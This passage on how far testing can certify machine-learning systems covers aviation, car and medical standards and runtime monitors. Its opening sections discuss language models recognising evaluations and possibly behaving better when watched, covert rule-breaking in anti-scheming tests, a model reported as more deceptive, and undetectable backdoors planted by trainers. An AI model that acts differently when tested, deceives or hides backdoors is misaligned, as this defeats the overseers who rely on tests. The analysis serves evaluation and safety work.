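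Repeating the laboratory test 3,000 times would have produced 3,000 passes. Those statistics would have been correct for laboratory conditions but useless for predicting how the cars performed on the road. Measurements in ordinary use exposed the difference.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect tests, but a language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because test requests often look artificial. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning it rated a random test above a random real conversation 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, says that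 models have since become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

Recognising a test matters if it changes how a model behaves, and there is some evidence that it does. In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that the share of test runs in which the model o3 took covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The models' written reasoning also mentioned being tested, and covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. The test scenarios were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

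The zero-failure bound is weaker if a model can recognise tests. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises one. If it recognises 90% of them, 3,000 clean runs provide only as much evidence about failures in use as 300 unrecognised runs, and if it recognises all of them, the runs provide no such evidence. More realistic tests help, as does checking a sample of what the model does for real customers.

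Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a stricter limit in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a customer can hide a way to change the classifier's answers, and no practical amount of testing would find an input on which the altered classifier differs from an honest one. For some types of model, even a customer who can read all the weights can't detect the change.

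The proof shows that such a model can exist, but it is not evidence that anyone has sold one. It concerns deliberate sabotage, and there is no reason to expect bad behaviour that arises by accident in training to be as well hidden. Customers also have some defences. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that for some mathematically simple tasks a customer can remove the effect of a hidden change without detecting it. A limit in the harness, such as the refund agent's $100 check, also holds whatever is hidden in the model. But the proof does mean that no amount of testing can be relied on to clear a model whose trainer may have sabotaged it.

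Tests can still find serious problems in models that may be able to tell when they are being tested. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

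A failed test of this kind is stronger evidence than a passed one. If GPT-6.1 Astra didn't recognise the tests, they showed how it was likely to behave in similar situations in use. If it did, it misbehaved even though it knew it was being tested. A model that passes the same tests might be better behaved, or it might only be better at recognising them.

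## Do certification methods from aviation, cars and medicine carry over?

Certification methods for conventional software carry over to the code that runs a network, but not to what the network has learned. For the learned part, newer schemes for aircraft, cars and medical devices call for evidence about data, training and performance. The European aviation rules are still drafts, and for now they exclude any network whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Language models are largely outside the aviation schemes, and the schemes for cars and medical devices suit them poorly.

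### How DO-178C connects code to requirements

Developers of aircraft software follow a standard called DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011. They first work out how much harm a failure could do. This sets the software's level, which determines how much evidence they must produce:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, branch and MC/DC |
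| B | Hazardous | Statement and branch |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |
| E | None | None |

Developers write high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. For levels A to C, they refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn directly into code. They must also be able to trace each requirement to its code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. In the door function, the rule that moving trains keep their doors locked traces to the comparison `speed == 0` and to the test at 40 km/h.

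Structural coverage then exposes code that no requirement calls for, such as a forgotten line, added to make some trial easier, that opens the doors at exactly 299 km/h. Tests based on the requirements would probably never run that line.

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains why neither method works for a network. Training sets all the weights together, so nobody can match an individual weight to a requirement. The code does trace to requirements, but only to ones such as "multiply these two tables of numbers".

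As with the sign classifier, a few tests are enough to cover that code, and even MC/DC asks for little more. A network described below, which estimates a helicopter's weight, keeps many of its intermediate values between 0 and 1 with a function like this:

```
function clamp(x):
    if x < 0: return 0
    if x > 1: return 1
    return x
```

Testing this function with the inputs −1, 0.5 and 2 achieves 100% MC/DC. Since the rest of the code is mostly loops, a developer could meet aviation's strictest coverage requirement with a handful of tests.

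### A network that meets the standard at Level D

Dmitriev and colleagues nevertheless argue that a developer can certify some networks under the existing standard. They propose finishing training before the software process begins and treating the trained network as low-level requirements. This is reasonable because a network's formula and weights specify exactly what the program must compute. The proposal resembles Kästner's view that a trained model is a specification.

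DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at Level D, so nobody has to trace the weights to anything. The researchers checked the remaining objectives one by one. The tables for development, requirements and testing contain 19, of which 10 apply at Level D. Three more come from other tables, but two of those don't apply to a network handled in this way. That leaves 11, which amount to the following:

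| What Level D requires | How a network can meet it |
|---|---|
| Consistent high-level requirements that trace to the needs of the whole system | People write them in ordinary language before training |
| A software architecture | The network is one component among conventional ones |
| A program that meets its high-level requirements under normal and abnormal conditions | Tests based on those requirements |
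| A program that loads and works on the aircraft's computer | Tests on that computer |
| Tests for every high-level requirement | A reviewer compares the tests with the requirements |

The analysis is convincing as a reading of the standard, but it isn't evidence that the network is reliable. Level D treats all software much like a black box, and passengers are protected because a failure would have only minor effects. At Level C and above, developers must show that the low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable. A supplement to the standard, DO-331, would let them use tests of the network as evidence for many of these objectives, but Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that the supplement doesn't solve the problems of traceability and coverage.

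### Operational domain, data and training

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes a different process for the learned part of a system. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 describes a W made of two Vs. In the first V, developers train a model and verify what it has learned. In the second, they turn the model into software for the aircraft and verify that the software still behaves like the trained model.

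In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026), Valot, Mechouche and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA worked through this process. A helicopter has no sensor for its weight, so crews add up the weights of the empty aircraft, people, fuel and cargo, using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. A better estimate could improve terrain warnings and show how much each part has worn. The researchers assumed that the estimator would be Level C.

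The process begins with the operational domain, the stated conditions under which the system is meant to work. Developers then define a version of it for the network alone, which may be narrower and may include sensor properties such as camera blur. The helicopter network receives 14 measurements, including speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart during takeoff. Its domain consists of a range for each measurement and rules that exclude combinations where data are too scarce or the network performs badly. If a takeoff falls outside the domain, the software marks the estimate as invalid.

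Ranges work well for speed and altitude but not for pictures, as in the stop sign example. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) complain that EASA requires developers to define the system's domain without giving them further guidance on how to do it. They propose a standard table format, which produced a more detailed domain for a collision-avoidance system than earlier attempts had. The definition matters because every later accuracy figure applies only within the stated domain, and two teams could define it differently for the same aircraft.

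Developers must also record where the data came from, who labelled them and how accurate they are, and must show that the data are complete and representative. They divide the data into three sets, one for training, one for choosing between versions of the model, and one for the final test. In safety-related applications, the final test set may not share any data with the other two. EASA warns that if the model fails this test and the developers then improve it, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

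Developers then train the model and verify it on the test set. They must also check that small disturbances don't change its output much, and that it still works in adverse conditions such as fog.

### What the helicopter tests established

Valot and colleagues found that they could not specify the right output for each takeoff, so most of their requirements are statistical:

| Requirement | Result |
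|---|---|
| Average error below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight | 1.9% |
| Estimates account for more than 80% of the variation in weight (R²) | 84.9% |
| 99% confidence that the average error for takeoffs in general is below 3.15% | Below 2% |
| 99% confidence that R² for takeoffs in general is above 76% | Above 82.8% |
| The smallest possible change to the inputs moves the output by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Met on sampled inputs with two number formats |
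| No intermediate result goes outside its permitted range | Shown with interval arithmetic |
| The deployed network gives exactly the same outputs as the trained one | Met in 8 of 9 configurations |

The second requirement is there because a low average error can be misleading. If most helicopters take off at similar weights, a program that always predicts the average weight may have a small error, but its R² will be 0.

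The test set had 2,110 takeoffs, and the researchers calculated that they needed at least 1,811 for the confidence they wanted. To find the confidence limits, they resampled the test results 10,000 times and measured how much the averages varied. This accounts for chance in which takeoffs ended up in the test set, but it can't correct for kinds of takeoff missing from the fleet's records.

The requirements also allow rare, large errors. For a helicopter with a maximum takeoff weight of 5,000 kg, a network could estimate the takeoff weight exactly on 99 takeoffs out of 100 and 1,000 kg too low on the other. Its average error would be only 10 kg, or 0.2% of the maximum weight. If takeoff weights have a standard deviation of 400 kg, its R² would be about 94%. The network would easily pass both accuracy requirements, yet the crew on the hundredth takeoff might get no warning that their helicopter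 was too heavy to clear a ridge. Adding a limit on the share of large underestimates would help.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

In the second V, developers write down exactly what the trained network computes, implement that description, and check the result. Valot and colleagues replaced some of the network's operations with the clamp function because the originals were slow to compute or had no upper limit. This substitution changes the network's answers, so developers may have to train it further and test its accuracy again. A code generator that already meets aviation standards then produced most of the program.

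The team stored the weights in a separate data file so that it could retrain the network without changing the code. DO-178C requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from such a file. Dmitriev and colleagues had rejected using a separate file because they considered this verification impossible for a large network.

The helicopter team met part of this requirement by limiting the size of the weights, so that the calculations stay within range for any permitted weights file. But a file of zeros would also be permitted, and the network would then give the same answer for every takeoff. The accuracy of each new set of weights therefore still has to be checked on test data.

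An earlier paper, Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, describes four levels at which two versions of a network can match. They can share the same mathematical formula, the same number format, the same order of calculations, or the same execution on the hardware, including every rounding step. The last level gives identical outputs. A looser match may be enough if the trained network has some margin to spare:

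```
average error of deployed network
    ≤ average error of trained network + largest difference between their outputs
```

The helicopter network had an average error of 1.9%, and the limit was 3%. Its deployed version could therefore differ from the original network by almost 1.1% of the maximum takeoff weight on every input and still meet that limit.

The team required identical outputs anyway, so that the test results for the trained network would apply directly to the deployed one. The one configuration that failed used a processor instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding step instead of two. The outputs matched once the team told the compiler not to use that instruction.

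They checked for identical outputs only on the test set, but this is stronger evidence than the same number of accuracy tests would be. The program performs the same thousands of calculations for each takeoff, so a difference in rounding would probably have shown up in at least one of the 2,110 takeoffs tested. Engineers can use the program's structure to reason from tested inputs to untested ones, as they did for the door function, but they can't reason this way about whether the network's estimate is right.

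### Objectives that testing can't settle

Critics of learning assurance can object that developers can check some of its objectives only by experiment, and others not at all. The helicopter case supports the first point. The requirement about small changes applies to every possible input, but the team checked it on samples and calculated a confidence limit, which can't rule out a larger effect on an untested input. The team also raised all 350 input values together, though raising some and lowering others, as in adversarial examples, might have had a larger effect.

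The second half applies best to the objective that developers provide "generalisation bounds", which are guarantees about how much worse a model could do in use than in training. EASA gives a well-known formula for such a bound:

```
gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )
```

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how complex a rule this type of model can learn, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If *n* is 100 times *d* and both are large, the formula allows a gap of 23 percentage points. Reducing the gap to one point would take about 124,000 examples for each unit of *d*. For a neural network, *d* is typically at least as large as the number of weights, so a sign classifier with 1.7 million weights would need around 200 billion labelled pictures.

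EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large models "without an unreasonable amount of training data". It suggests using bounds based on the test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity. With 10,000 independent test pictures, a developer can be 99% confident that the true error rate is at most about 1.5 percentage points above the measured one. Developers can meet the objective this way, but it then becomes ordinary statistical testing, which assumes that the test pictures resemble those in use.

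Completeness of the data is even harder to establish. One of EASA's suggestions is to divide the domain into cells and count the examples in each. If we split each of the helicopter's 14 measurements into ten ranges, and use only one value of each per takeoff, there are 10<sup>14</sup> cells. The 2,110 test takeoffs can fill at most 2,110 of them.

The agency also recommends evaluating the model on all pairs of measurements. There are 91 pairs with 100 combinations each, or 9,100 combinations in total, and each takeoff covers 91 of them. A test set of this size could therefore cover every pairwise combination that occurs in practice. As with combination testing of conventional software, it could still miss a problem that depends on three measurements at once.

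EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for these objectives. The project studied how representative data are and how well models generalise and how robust the models are, and it proposed a general development procedure (EASA, 2024). One of its methods compresses the data into two or three dimensions and plots them, so that an empty area may reveal missing examples. But a plot can look evenly filled even when the data contain no examples with snow. EASA concluded from the project that developers must assess completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement.

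Supporters of the process can reply that regulators accept experimental evidence in other fields, and that they have limited the risk by restricting the software's level. EASA will initially accept networks trained on labelled examples at Level C or below, and networks trained on unlabelled data only at Level D. This avoids the one-in-a-billion requirement. For large aircraft, the usual limit for a failure with major effects is about one in 100,000 flight hours, and 300,000 representative hours without a failure would support a claim to meet it.

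This is a good defence of the process at Levels C and D, as long as developers describe the evidence accurately. They can usefully report that they found no violation in 2,110 takeoffs, but those tests don't show that the network is stable throughout its domain. The defence is also no reason to expect the same methods to work for Levels A and B.

### Where the aviation rules stand

In early December 2026, Europe had no binding rules in force for learned systems in aircraft. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

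In June 2026 the agency also released a proposed third issue of its concept paper. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge (EASA, 2026). It also covers systems that operate without a person present. The comment period closed on August 12.

The matching industry standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE began work on it in 2019. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and gave June 2026 as the planned publication date. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

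The first issue will apply only up to Level C, and only to models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before release. The presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is reasonable if the thresholds reflect the harm that errors do, but a network can meet a threshold that doesn't reflect harm, as in the example of the imaginary helicopter with one dangerous estimate in 100.

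Other authorities face the same gap. The UK CAA considers the existing specifications for small aircraft inadequate for learned systems, and its *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* concerns extra requirements for them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report, also describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

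### Cars

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, is similar to DO-178C. Developers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a level from A to D, with D the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. At level D, the standard highly recommends MC/DC.

ISO 26262 therefore has the same coverage problem, and it also deals only with malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a mistake in the code. A sign classifier can misread a stop sign in snow even if every chip and line of code worked as intended. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards like this, which arise because a function isn't good enough for the conditions.

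ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has a lower status than a full standard. Developers start from hazards at the level of the whole vehicle and derive requirements for the model and its data. They test the model, analyse how it could fail, and set out the evidence in a structured safety argument. They also plan how to monitor the model after release.

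The developer of a sign classifier would have to consider what happens if the car misses a stop sign, which misreadings the map or other sensors would catch, and how often the rest can be allowed to occur. The specification doesn't set a general limit on that rate, so the developer has to propose one and justify it. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same procedure and release classifiers with very different error rates. This is an old objection to process standards, although a written justification at least lets a reviewer challenge the number.

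Monitoring after release is especially important for cars, because nobody can list everything they will meet on the road, as Waymo's freeway incidents showed.

### Medicine

In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device usually has to submit it to the FDA again. This is a sensible precaution, because many of the software recalls in the agency's figures came from changes made after release. But it also discourages companies from retraining a model that has started to make mistakes. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. Congress gave the agency this power in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

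Suppose a company sells a network that looks for diabetic eye disease and wants to support a new camera later. Its plan would have three parts:

1. A description of the change: the company will retrain the network to read pictures from the new camera, and won't change what the device is for.
2. A protocol: the company states how it will collect and label the new pictures, how it will retrain and test the network, and what result is good enough. It might require the network to detect at least 90% of diseased eyes with the new camera, and to lose no more than one percentage point with the old ones.
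3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the company will limit the risks.

Under the plan, the company can release the retrained network without a new submission, but only if the network passes.

This addresses a weakness of ordinary regression testing, because the company has to choose the tests and the pass marks before it sees the results. The plan should also fix the size of the test set, since a measured detection rate of 90% on 200 diseased eyes has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The company needs fresh pictures from time to time, or later versions will gradually come to fit the old ones.

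A plan can cover only the changes and risks that somebody anticipated. If OpenAI had written one for GPT-4o with the tests it required at the time, the sycophantic update would still have passed. These plans therefore suit narrow changes, such as a new camera, better than general improvements to a model with many uses.

### Bounding a network with simpler code

If developers can't fully verify a network, they can put conventional code around it that limits the damage. EASA suggests monitoring the network's output while it runs and switching to a traditional backup if something looks wrong. The refund agent's $100 check is a simple monitor of this kind, and a helicopter could have one too:

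```
function weight_for_warnings(estimate, declared_weight, in_domain):
    if in_domain and estimate >= declared_weight - 500:
        return estimate
    return declared_weight
```

The declared weight is the crew's pessimistic total in kilograms. If it is at least the true weight, this function can't return a figure more than 500 kg too low, whatever the network outputs. Three tests achieve MC/DC for the decision. Full coverage is informative here because the code implements the safety requirement itself.

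The guarantee reduces the network's benefit, because a helicopter that is 600 kg lighter than declared will be treated as if it weighed the declared amount. The guarantee fails if the crew forgets to declare some cargo.

Forcing an output into a plausible range is much weaker protection. The helicopter network's final clamp keeps its weight estimate between the empty weight and the maximum takeoff weight, so the estimate for an overloaded helicopter would look plausible but be too low.

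A good monitor needs a reliable reference to check against and a safe action to fall back on, and a monitor for a sign classifier often has neither. The car could compare the classifier's answer with a map, but a map won't show a temporary stop sign at roadworks, and braking hard whenever the two disagree would be dangerous. A monitor that detected misread signs from the picture alone would have to be another sign reader, with the same problems as the first.

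As with N-version programming, developers can't assume that a network and its monitor will fail independently. A faulty speed sensor, for example, could cause errors in both. EASA therefore says that developers may have to show that the monitor is independent of the network. For now, it also doesn't let them assign a lower level to software in the learned part of a system on the grounds that other parts protect against its failures.

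### Language models

EASA's proposed rules don't cover language models. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the November 2025 proposal covers models trained on labelled or unlabelled data, and that the agency will add generative AI later. The first issue of ED-324 also excludes language models, because they learn mostly from unlabelled text and developers often train them further by reinforcement learning. EUROCAE's report on reinforcement learning isn't due until mid-2027.

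Extending the scope of the W-shaped process would not be enough to make it fit language models. Developers would also have to define an operational domain for open-ended text and show that a collection of web pages is complete and representative of that domain. They might also struggle to show that the deployed model gives the same outputs as the tested one, since a server's load can change a language model's answers.

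EASA allows developers to reuse ready-made models and rely partly on the supplier's documentation, but expects them to identify and deactivate any functions they don't need. An airline that built a maintenance assistant on a general chatbot wouldn't need its ability to write poems or give legal advice. The airline could tell the model to refuse such requests, or filter them in the surrounding software, but nobody knows how to find all the weights responsible and switch them off without affecting the model's other abilities.

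The car and medical schemes don't exclude language models in the same way. A carmaker could write a safety argument for a voice assistant, and a medical company could propose a change plan for a device that summarises patients' records. Both would still need to define which outputs are acceptable, and the medical company would also need to predict what an update might change. Both tasks are easier if the model chooses from a short list of answers than if it writes freely.

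Aviation companies are already studying uses for learned systems outside the cockpit. For example, Lufthansa Group's investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model was on the agenda for an EASA (2025) research event. EASA (2026) suggests that a tool used by an approved organisation may not need its own qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If a language model wrote the code for an aircraft's door controls, engineers could trace that code to its requirements and measure its coverage as DO-178C prescribes. These methods would not work on a maintenance assistant's advice, so a qualified mechanic would have to check it each time.
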